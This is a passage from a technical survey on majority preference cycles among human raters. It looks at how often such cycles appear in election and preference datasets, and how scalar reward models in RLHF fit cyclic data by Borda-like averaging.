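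Raters meet the single-crossing condition if they agree on how good and how long each response is, and differ only in how much weight they give to length. As that weight increases, the preference between any two responses shifts in one direction, so it can switch at most once. No ordering of the three types in the 45/30/25 population is single-crossing, because each type disagrees with the other two on one pair. Whichever type is in the middle disagrees with both its neighbours on that pair, so the preference switches twice.

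Like single-peakedness, single-crossing does not rule out cycles when raters' choices are noisy. The 64/36 population has a cycle even though it is single-crossing, since a preference can switch at most once between two types.

#### Weights spread symmetrically around a centre

A rater's utility may be a weighted sum of several features, such as accuracy, style and length. Cycles are then impossible if the weights are distributed symmetrically around a central rater, meaning that for every rater whose weights differ from the central rater's, there is another whose weights differ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

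For each response, the utilities of two such opposite raters average to the central rater's utility. So if the central rater prefers A to B, at least one of the two does too. The whole population divides into such pairs, so at least half of it prefers A, and no majority can disagree with the central rater.

This result also holds with Bradley-Terry noise. Each pair of opposite raters acts like the two equal-sized noisy types discussed earlier, whose majority always prefers the option with the higher combined utility. A normal distribution of weights is symmetric, so a researcher who assumes normal weights and Bradley-Terry noise rules out population cycles before seeing any data.

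#### The 64% majority result

*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) replaces symmetry with a weaker condition. When utilities are weighted sums, the density of the weights must be concave over a region with no holes or dents. The distribution can then be lopsided, but it must have a single hump rather than separate clusters.

Under this condition, at least 1/e of the raters (about 36.8%) share any given preference of the average rater, whose weights are the population averages. If more than 63.2% of raters prefer A to B, the average rater does too, since otherwise at least 36.8% would prefer B. Majorities above 63.2% therefore all follow the average rater's ranking and cannot form a cycle. Rounding up gives the 64% in the title.

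In a loop of three options, the smallest majority can be at most two thirds in an unrestricted population and only slightly less in a single-humped one. The gap is much larger for longer loops. With ten options, every majority in the loop can be 90% in an unrestricted population, but in a single-humped one at least one must be no larger than 63.2%.

Weaker cycles remain possible, even in a population with no separate groups of raters. If each rater has two weights and the population is spread evenly over a triangle of weights centred on zero, some sets of three responses produce a cycle in which every majority is 5/9, or 55.6%.

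### Which conditions are plausible for text

Value restriction seems plausible for many ordinary prompts. If one of three responses contains an obvious mistake, almost nobody will rank it first, so the three are very unlikely to form a cycle. A few careless raters will not change this unless they outnumber the raters with the reverse rankings.

The condition is less plausible when each response could reasonably be judged best. Suppose one response is thorough, another is friendly and a third is brief. Each could be some raters' favourite and others' last choice, and the rankings needed for a cycle could all be present. Whether they are common enough to produce one has to be determined from data.

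Single-peakedness is a reasonable assumption when responses differ mainly in one attribute for which each rater has an ideal level, such as length or formality. It is harder to defend when responses differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, because they can't then be ordered along a single line. It could fail even for length, since some raters might prefer both a one-line answer and a full explanation to anything in between.

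Single-crossing might hold for raters who differ mainly in expertise, but this is untested, and raters also differ in taste and politics. Symmetry is also untested, and it is doubtful for a population with a large group of raters who have similar tastes and a smaller group whose tastes are far from theirs in one direction. The single-hump condition would fail if the two groups are clearly separate.

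A developer could test these conditions by asking a random group of raters to rank three responses to each prompt in a sample, then comparing how many raters gave each ranking with how many gave its reverse.

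## How often majority cycles appear in ballots and preference datasets

Elections with ranked ballots almost always have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for one in nearly 2,000 elections and over 20,000 polls from a free online voting service.

| Contests | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
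|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.63% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% | 9 | 33 |

The averages for the online polls cover only those with a winner.

Both US exceptions are weak cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Eight voters could have broken the cycle by moving Arab above Worlobah. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

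With thousands of voters, chance can create or hide a cycle only when some of the majorities are very narrow. If voter populations often had strong cycles among political candidates, those cycles would have appeared in these counts.

Cycles are also rare in surveys of voters. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. They list only two other national elections from the earlier literature that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

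A cycle can be unlikely even when majorities are narrow. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, a green party, by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so reversing the other two results would create a cycle. But only respondents who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last help to reverse both, and just 50 of the 938 respondents chose that order. It puts D66, the party in the middle of the political spectrum, last, which few voters do. Barbaro and Kurella found that ideological distance strongly predicts how people rate parties, so preferences are roughly single-peaked.

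Chatbot responses have no obvious equivalent of the left-right scale, so the record of elections is weak evidence about them.

### Ties and cycles below the winner

A contest can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, so the share of contests without a winner is not the same as the share with a cycle. Many online polls are small, which makes ties more likely. Ten people choosing at random between two options split evenly 25% of the time. Todd and Volić mark two of the 14 Scottish elections without a winner as ties under one of the voting rules they compare, but they do not divide the 26% of online polls without a winner into ties and cycles.

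Small polls also produce more cycles by chance. Andrew Myers, who runs the online voting service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*. Larger polls may differ from small ones in other ways, but we would expect this increase if ties and chance cycles explained most of the polls without a winner.

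The count also excludes any cycle among the losers of a contest with a clear winner. Such cycles matter for a reward model, which has to score all the responses, not just identify the best one. Barbaro and Kurella found such cycles in four elections. Across all their surveys, five of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle, or 0.06%.

### Data in which measurements act as voters

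Cycles are more common in some other kinds of data. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, treated sports results, music charts and quality-of-life indicators as ballots. In their Formula 1 data, each race in a season is a "voter" that ranks the drivers. They analysed 12 kinds of data and generated 500 elections from each kind, drawing 15 candidates and 30 votes at random for every election.

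Overall, 86% of these elections had a Condorcet winner. The figure was about 96% for the kinds of data in which voters agreed most, and 37% for rankings of cities. Another 8% of all the elections had only a "weak" winner, an option that loses to no other but ties with at least one. The remaining 6% must contain a majority cycle, because every option in them loses to some other option. A path that keeps moving from an option to one that beats it must eventually revisit an option, because there are finitely many.

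For the city rankings, the same subtraction leaves 35% with a certain cycle. But all 500 of those elections come from a single table of 216 cities and 12 indicators, so they amount to one example, and an unusual one. The indicators measure different aspects of city life, so there is little reason to expect them to agree.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same problem in benchmarks for language models. They let metrics vote on the models in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. In formal logic, the three metrics gave these rankings:

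| Metric | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

This is the textbook cycle, with each majority at two thirds.

Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found that some choice of models and metrics produces a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But majorities were transitive in 93.65% of the 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects they tested, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Majorities were always transitive with three accuracy metrics, and 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

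In their results for OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, majorities gave a full ranking of the models on 40 of 80 datasets. On another 21, one model beat all the others, but the majorities among the rest were not transitive.

### TASTE: designers' rankings of AI-generated images

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic design, provides a direct count of majority cycles in AI preference data. The study recruited ten professional designers and split them into two panels of five. For each prompt, the designers compared images from four models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) without knowing which model had made which image. The four images for each prompt form six pairs.

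One panel judged overall preference and four aesthetic criteria. The other judged overall preference and three criteria about how well the image follows its description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, for a total of 720 prompts and 3,600 sets of six comparisons.

In the released data, no designer's answers are intransitive. This is surprising, because if designers independently misjudged even 1% of comparisons, about 100 of the 3,600 sets would contain a circle. The designers may have kept their answers consistent, since they continued until their ranking was settled. The processing may also have removed some circles. Zhu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each designer's six answers and analyzed the resulting rankings, which are always transitive. Any majority cycle in their results therefore comes from pooling these rankings.

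A prompt counts as cyclic if the majority preferences of the five designers contain a cycle anywhere among the four images. The comparison sets, each with four items and five raters, come from three older datasets: rankings of sushi, film ratings from MovieLens, and rankings of AI-generated images from HPSv2. Agreement in the table is the average Kendall's tau between two raters, which is the share of item pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently.

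| Data | Majority cycles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (aesthetics panel) | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Mood and tone | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Visual hierarchy | 8.7% | 0.13 |
| Colour harmony | 13.8% | 0.10 |
| Typography (aesthetics panel) | 7.5% | 0.12 |
| Overall preference (descriptions panel) | 15.0% | 0.16 |
| Colour accuracy | 11.3% | 0.14 |
| Spatial accuracy | 15.0% | 0.18 |
| Typography (descriptions panel) | 6.2% | 0.22 |
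| Sushi | 10.7% | 0.14 |
| MovieLens | 14.6% | 0.22 |
| HPSv2, four best models | 6.0% | 0.30 |
| Random rankings | 21.1% | 0 |

A panel can have a cycle and still have a winner, so these rates are not comparable with the share of elections that lack a winner. When five raters rank four options at random, only 13.9% of panels lack a winner, so about a third of the panels with a cycle still have one.

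Only four of the nine criteria have significantly fewer cycles than random rankings would. With 80 prompts per criterion, random rankings would produce about 17 cycles, plus or minus four, so the 12 cycles for spatial accuracy could easily be due to chance. Across all nine criteria, though, there are 84 cycles on 720 prompts (11.7%), while random rankings would produce about 152, so the designers clearly weren't ranking at random.

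In the comparison datasets, more agreement does not always mean fewer cycles. MovieLens raters agree more than sushi raters but produce more cycles. This may be because MovieLens ratings run from 1 to 5 and often tie, so part of each ranking is arbitrary.

#### Do low rates rule out factions?

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the designers do not form factions with incompatible tastes. They argue that factions would raise the cycle rate above the rate for random rankings, while a weak shared order with individual noise would lower it below that rate. They therefore recommend a single reward model over one that represents several groups.

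The argument fails for the simplest kind of faction, because two error-free factions never produce a cycle in a panel of five. Suppose 69% of designers rank the four images one way and 31% rank them in exactly the opposite order. The average agreement between two designers is then 0.14, close to the 0.15 average across the TASTE criteria. The cycle rate is zero, so this population would pass the test better than any of the real data did.

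Three factions can produce many cycles on some prompts even when the average rate across prompts is low. A panel of five drawn from the 45/30/25 population forms a cycle 33% of the time. If a little over a third of prompts divided designers like this and the rest produced no cycles, the overall rate would be about 12%, as in TASTE.

Chance could also explain all of the cycles. The population cannot have a cycle under the Luce model, but if the four images have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, agreement is 0.15 and roughly 10% of panels of five form a cycle. The shared order that Zhu and colleagues propose fits their data well, but the cycle rate does not distinguish it from the alternatives.

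Because the same five designers judged every prompt in their panel, a better test would be whether the same people repeatedly side with each other, as they should if there were two camps. When Zhu and colleagues compared the designers in pairs, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria of the aesthetics panel, and the other panel had a similar outlier on three of its four criteria. They interpret this as one person with low agreement, not a faction. But in a panel of five, a faction that makes up a fifth of all designers would usually appear as one or two people. More prompts would not help much, since the dataset would still represent only ten designers.

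Much larger panels would help distinguish cycles in the population from cycles that appear only by chance in a sample. For example, about 5,000 people ranked the ten kinds of sushi, so the full dataset could show whether any three kinds form a cycle in the population. A panel of five drawn from it is too small to show this.

### Why text datasets rarely show cycles

A majority cycle can appear in a dataset only if raters have compared at least three responses to the same prompt, the compared pairs form a loop, and several raters have judged each pair. Most data for training reward models do not meet these conditions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) lists one annotator per prompt for both HH (169,352 comparisons) and PRISM (27,172), so neither dataset can show what a majority of annotators prefers on a given prompt.

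Counting how often model A's answers beat model B's across prompts can still produce a cycle among models, even when a single rater ranks all the individual answers consistently.

Even a very large preference dataset may be unable to reveal majority cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. Nearly all of them come from SHP-2, a dataset built from Reddit and Stack Exchange that labels one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Each score combines many people's votes, but these labels can't form a cycle because the preferred comment always has the higher score. Jahan and colleagues tested transitivity in the judgments of language models, not in those of human majorities.

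Community Alignment, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, comes closer. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. For the first turn of each conversation, the researchers asked a language model to write three responses that reflect diverse values, and added one ordinary response. This makes each response more likely to be somebody's favourite, which is when cycles are most plausible.

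But the raters only picked the best of the four responses. Each pick counts as three comparisons, between the chosen response and each of the others, and doesn't record how the rater would rank the other three. Between any two responses, the majority therefore favors the one that more raters picked, so the majorities cannot form a cycle even when the population's majority preferences do.

If the raters in the 45/30/25 population pick their favourite of the three responses, 45% pick A, 30% pick B and 25% pick C. In the resulting comparisons, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 64% of the time. These data fit the ranking A, B, C, although 55% of the raters prefer C to A. Asking the same raters to rank all three responses would have revealed the cycle.

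The theoretical literature has so far relied on political data for its examples. Liu and colleagues proved that cycles become almost certain when a fixed panel ranks enough responses, and their evidence that cycles occur in the real world is a study of elections.

### Looking for several orderings instead

Factions need not produce cycles, so researchers can also look for factions directly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits mixtures of Bradley-Terry raters to pairwise choices, allowing for random answers. Most of the data are repeated answers from language models, but the paper also uses human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a runaway car should hit.

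The human choices fitted a mixture with an effective number of 2.6 orderings. The effective number is 2 for two equally common orderings, 3 for three, and lower when one ordering dominates. Moral dilemmas probably divide people more than most chatbot prompts do, so the figure may not apply to ordinary preference data.

An extra ordering in the fit may not correspond to a real group of people. If raters' errors do not follow the logistic curve, a second component may improve the fit just by correcting its shape. In tests on artificial data, Chawla and colleagues recovered mixtures of up to four orderings well, but they generated the data from the same model they fitted. Records of which person gave which answers would allow a more direct check of whether the groups are real.

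## What a scalar reward model learns from cyclic data

A scalar reward model gives each response one number, so its predictions cannot form a cycle. If the training data contain a cycle, the model still assigns scores, and which response scores highest depends on the training loss and on how often raters compared each pair.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

Suppose a developer collects unlimited labels for one prompt and shows raters every pair of responses equally often. Up to a constant factor, the training loss is then

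L = −Σ [P(A over B) log σ(s(A) − s(B)) + P(B over A) log σ(s(B) − s(A))]

where s is the score and the sum runs over all pairs. This is the cross-entropy between the pooled probabilities and the model's predictions. For a single pair, it is lowest when the prediction equals the pooled probability. If the data are cyclic, no set of scores can achieve this on every pair at once.

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero. For A, this gives

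Σ P(A over X) = Σ σ(s(A) − s(X))

where X runs over the other responses. The left side adds up A's true probabilities of winning, and the right side adds up the predicted ones. The fitted model therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong.

A response's Borda score is its average probability of beating a random opponent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores put responses in the order of their Borda scores. A short proof by Halpern and colleagues adds 1/2 to both sides of the equation, as if A were also compared with itself. The right side is then a sum over all the responses, and it is the same function of the fitted score for every response. This function increases with the score, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

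The equation is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that the data came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which case the Borda order is also the true order. Siththaranjan and colleagues asked what happens when the data come from raters who disagree. They call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but is not an input to the reward model.

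For the 45/30/25 population, the fit looks like this:

| Response | Probabilities of winning | Borda sum | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 against B, 0.45 against C | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 against A, 0.75 against C | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.55 against A, 0.25 against B | 0.80 | −0.27 |

The model ranks A first and C last, although 55% of raters prefer C to A. It predicts 0.53 for A over B, 0.58 for B over C and 0.38 for C over A, each 0.17 below the true probability. The three errors are equal because each response's errors against its two opponents must cancel.

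#### A threshold of one third

If all raters belong to the three types ABC, BCA and CAB, with shares a1, a2 and a3, the Borda sums are 1 + a1 − a2 for A, 1 + a2 − a3 for B and 1 + a3 − a1 for C. A therefore scores above B exactly when fewer than a third of raters are BCA raters. Only BCA raters prefer B to A, so the majority prefers A to B whenever their share is below one half. If their share is between a third and a half, the reward model ranks B above A even though the majority prefers A.

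In the 45/30/25 population, only the ABC raters exceed a third, and the model reverses only the majority for C over A. This is the weakest majority, which Condorcet's method would also drop. If the shares are instead 40%, 38% and 22%, two types exceed a third, and the model ranks the responses B, A, C. This ranking reverses two majorities, the 62% who prefer A to B and the 60% who prefer C to A. Condorcet's method would still rank them A, B, C.

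The fit can also contradict majorities that contain no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Three of the five prefer blue to either other colour. But red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons and blue wins only 6, so red gets the highest score, although blue would get it if green were left out.

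Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Borda scores favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots can feel like "the safe average". That is plausible, but safety training also has this effect, and the theory alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

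#### Do trained models behave this way?

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everybody's utility for an option was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore keeps rising past 0.8, but the Borda score falls there from about 0.9 to 0.45, because these options have zero utility half the time and then lose almost every comparison. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

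They also trained reward models on HH, a public dataset in which half of the labels mark the more helpful response and the other half mark the less harmful one. They tested these models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52% of prompts, the model trained on harmlessness labels on 4%, and the model trained on both on 25%. The disagreement came from the raters' instructions and not from their tastes, but the reward model could not distinguish between the two.

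### What a cycle costs in accuracy and loss

In the textbook cycle with three equal groups, every response has a Borda sum of 1, so all three fitted scores are equal. The model predicts 0.5 for every pair, although the true probabilities are 2/3 in one direction and 1/3 in the other.

The fitted scalar model gives all three responses equal scores, so it predicts the labels no better than chance. Other scores could do slightly better. The best ranking agrees with two of the three majorities, so it correctly predicts 2/3 of the labels on two pairs and 1/3 on the third, an accuracy of 5/9, or 55.6%. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the probability for the pair directly could follow all three majorities and reach 66.7%.

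For any cycle of three, the best ranking contradicts only the weakest majority. If that majority has size m, the ranking's accuracy is (2m − 1)/3 lower than that of predicting the majority choice on every pair. In the 45/30/25 population, m is 0.55, so the loss is 3.3 percentage points (63.3% against 66.7%). Training does not always find the best ranking. In the 40/38/22 population, the ranking A, B, C would predict 60% of labels correctly, but the fitted order B, A, C predicts 52%.

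In the textbook cycle, a model with the true probabilities has a cross-entropy loss of 0.637 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Equal scores have a loss of 0.693, an excess of about 0.057 nats. The smallest majority in the 45/30/25 cycle is much smaller than in the textbook cycle, but the excess loss is slightly larger, at 0.058.

This is because the loss depends on the odds around the whole cycle. For any set of scores, the implied odds for A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1. The pooled odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in the textbook cycle and to about 8.6 in the 45/30/25 population.

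### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

Everything so far assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. If one pair of the textbook cycle is missing from the data, scores can fit the other two exactly.

| Missing pair | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A over C: 0.80 | 0.33 |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A: 0.80 | 0.33 |
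| B and C | C, A, B | C over B: 0.80 | 0.33 |

If the training data has no comparisons between A and C, the model multiplies the 2 to 1 odds for A over B and B over C, and predicts that A beats C at 4 to 1. In fact, C beats A at 2 to 1. The excess loss on the training data is zero, so the developer can't detect the error from the training run. Pásztor and colleagues use this case to argue that a policy trained on such scores depends on which comparisons happen to be in the dataset.

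The fitted order is also A, B, C when raters compare A with C half as often as the other two pairs, rather than never. The model then predicts that A beats C with probability 0.58. In the 45/30/25 population, C ranks last when the data cover all three pairs equally but first when they include no comparisons of B with C.

#### Popular responses and near-copies

Developers usually compare responses written by a language model, which produces some responses more often than others. The opponent in the Borda score is then a random draw from the language model's responses, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

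Near-copies have the same effect. Suppose the 45/30/25 raters compare A, B, C and a paraphrase of C that they like exactly as much as C. Each response's probabilities of beating the other three now add up to 1.60 for A, 1.80 for B and 1.30 for each version of C. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but B overtakes A because it does well against C and is now also compared with C's paraphrase.

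Language models produce many wordings of the same answer, so this problem is hard to avoid. Halpern and colleagues describe a loss that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but a developer who uses it must first decide how to measure similarity.

Munos and colleagues contrast the scalar reward model with a model that takes both responses as input. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, such a model learns the pooled probability for each pair, which does not depend on how often the pair appears. With limited data, it still predicts rare pairs less well, which reduces its advantage over the scalar model.

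The scores can depend on sampling even without cyclic majorities. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores depend on the sampling distribution when they cannot match the true preferences. The colours also show this dependence, since adding or removing green changes the winner.

### Richer representations and the cost of agreement

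The Borda result assumes that each response's score can be set independently. But a real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Suppose the only feature is length, and every rater ranks a medium response first, a slightly longer one second and a very short one last. Raters prefer the longer response in both comparisons where the lengths differ greatly, so the fitted model rewards length and scores the longest response above the medium one.

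Dong and colleagues ask how the richness of the features affects the fit to pooled labels. In their set-up, a network turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes a score from it. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

Let p be the pooled probability for a pair, and let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from it. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

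excess loss = average of D(p, q) + average of D(q, σ(score difference))

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra cross-entropy from predicting the second probability when the first is true. The first part is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining probabilities onto a single scale.

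The textbook cycle shows how the two parts trade off. If an embedding cannot distinguish A from C, q is 1/2, because A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the cycle appears in q. The embedding loss is then zero and the agreement cost is 0.057 nats, so the total is the same.

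#### The cycle sum and the lower bound

To measure how far three responses are from fitting a single scale, Dong and colleagues add up the log-odds around the loop:

C = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A).

Any set of scores makes this cycle sum zero. It is 2.08 for the textbook cycle and 2.15 for the 45/30/25 population. They prove that the agreement cost is at least

(1/18) × average of kC²

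where the average is over triples of responses drawn at random, and k is the smallest value of q(1 − q) among the three pairs. For the textbook cycle with a full embedding, this bound is 0.012, and the true agreement cost is 0.038. (Both figures are lower than 0.057 per comparison would suggest because their sampling allows a response to meet itself.) So the bound is correct here but captures only about a third of the cost.

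Their main theorem combines the two parts. The excess loss is at least twice the mean squared difference between p and q, plus a term that grows with the share of triples that form a cycle and with the size of the majorities in those cycles. As an embedding becomes richer, the first term can only fall, but they also prove a lower bound on the cycle term that can only rise.

The theorem covers only scores whose prediction on each pair is no further from one half than the true probability q. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best fit to the 45/30/25 population violates it. The true probability of A over C is 0.45, so the condition allows predictions between 0.45 and 0.55, but the fitted scores give 0.62. The bound still holds in this example, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

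#### Tests on artificial and real preferences

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial raters and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). For the real data, they produced embeddings with pretrained language encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

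They conclude that both very small and very large embeddings can be suboptimal. The measured trade-off is real, but cycles alone cannot make a richer embedding worse. A score computed from a richer embedding does not have to use the extra features, so the lowest achievable excess loss cannot rise. If the total rises, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete optimisation or a restriction on the scores.

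A rising agreement cost measures any departure from the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't prove that there are majority cycles either. The snack experiment has no majority cycle, yet its cycle sum is 1.53, almost three quarters of the value for the textbook cycle. The tests show that a single scale fits these data imperfectly, but not how often majorities in the data form cycles.

The decomposition also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This method still implicitly gives each response a score, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before training, so it has the same problem.

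### What happens when a language model optimises the scores

Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of the last training step, in which the language model learns to write high-scoring responses under a penalty for change. The new probability of each response is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(βs)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the language model starts out writing A, B and C equally often, the fitted scores for the 45/30/25 population give these probabilities:

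| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 10 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 0% |

With weak optimisation, the language model still gives all three responses. With strong optimisation, it nearly always gives A, although a majority prefers C to A. Giving A is defensible, since every response loses to another and A loses by the smallest margin (45 to 55). But the scores don't show that the majorities form a cycle, because a population with a mild shared preference for A would produce the same scores.

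The outcome is also sensitive to small changes in the shares when the groups are nearly equal. If the shares are 34% ABC, 33% BCA and 33% CAB, A has the highest score. If one percentage point moves from the first group to the second, B does. Without a penalty, the language model would switch from always giving A to always giving B. Munos and colleagues make this argument with a similar population, and they prefer a method whose mix of responses changes gradually with the shares.

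Repeated training can make the language model keep switching between responses. Suppose that after one round it writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, and the developer collects new comparisons between its responses. Most opponents are now A, which C beats, so the new reward model gives C the highest score. Once the language model writes mostly C, B gets the highest score, and once it writes mostly B, A does. This happens even though each reward model correctly learns the average win rates in its own data. A strong penalty in every round for departing from the original language model would reduce the switching.

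Dong and colleagues reach a related result for training that alternates between fitting scores and shifting towards higher-scoring responses. The process can stop only when all the responses still in use have equal scores. This is almost true by definition, because their update has no penalty tying it to the original language model, so any remaining difference in scores keeps shifting the responses. Over ten rounds on artificial data, the total excess loss rose, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions.

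### A defence of scalar rewards

Training on scalar rewards works well even though they can easily contradict majorities. To explain this, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), argues that developers seldom pay for more than one label per comparison, and that this changes what fitting the reward model does.

They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different raters may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. Because each pair has only one label, the probabilities in the data are all 0 or 1, and a response's Borda sum is the number of comparisons it won.

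If one of n responses beat all the others, it has n − 1 wins and gets the highest score, because every other response has at most n − 2. If the labels match a complete ranking, each response has one more win than the response ranked just below it, so the scores reproduce the ranking. If the labels for three responses form a cycle, each response has one win and all three scores are equal.

The proof has a small gap when one response wins every comparison. Raising that response's score always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best fit and the equation for average win rates has no solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small penalty on large scores, which also works here.

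A more serious problem is that the guarantees concern the labels, not the population. Three raters from the 45/30/25 population who each label one pair produce a cycle 32% of the time. Their labels match the ranking A, B, C 24% of the time and one of the other five rankings 44% of the time. Under the theorem, the model respects the majority whenever the labels match a ranking, even though each "majority" here is one person. The winner then depends on who labelled which pair.

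The theorem also treats every prompt separately, whereas a reward model has to generalise across prompts. Suppose 70% of raters prefer thorough answers to friendly ones. Each prompt has a single label, 0 or 1, but a network trained on thousands of similar prompts will learn a probability close to 70% unless it memorises the individual labels. The fitted probabilities are then fractions again, and the order follows the ordinary Borda scores.

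Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's procedure as an example of one whose data could contain cycles, and say they know of no requirement that raters give a strict ranking. But if one rater does rank all the responses to a prompt, the guarantee amounts to reproducing that rater's ranking.

They acknowledge the limits of their defence, calling the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they recommend training only on the majority answer. The scores then rank responses by how many majorities each wins, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. This would correctly put blue first in the colours example. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes.

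This change gives a Condorcet winner the highest score if there is one, but it does not resolve a cycle. In the 45/30/25 population, each response wins one majority, so all three scores are equal and the language model keeps producing the responses in their original proportions. That is arguably better than an order that depends on the group shares, though the change treats a 55% majority the same as a 75% majority.

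A simpler defence is that cycles may do little harm on average. If one triple of responses in ten were a textbook cycle and a single scale fitted all the others perfectly, the excess loss would average about 0.006 nats per comparison. The best ranking would lose about one percentage point of accuracy. Few developers would notice losses this small, and other flaws in a reward model probably matter more. But the average is a poor guide to the affected prompts. On those, a strongly optimised language model could give the same response almost every time because of which pairs the raters happened to compare.

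## Training methods that represent cycles or model raters separately

Developers can respond to a cycle by removing it from the data, modeling each pair of responses directly, changing the training loss, or modeling different raters separately. With the 45/30/25 population, some of these methods always give A, some give a random mixture, and some give different people different answers.

### Correcting cycles as errors

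One common approach treats a cycle as a labelling mistake. *Voting with the Graph (2025)* justifies this for the case where a language model judges every pair of responses. If the responses have a true ranking, a wrong label contradicts many correct ones, so it usually belongs to more cycles than a correct label does. This argument does not apply to the 45/30/25 population, which has no true ranking. With only three responses, counting cycles also could not identify a wrong label, because all three comparisons belong to the same cycle.

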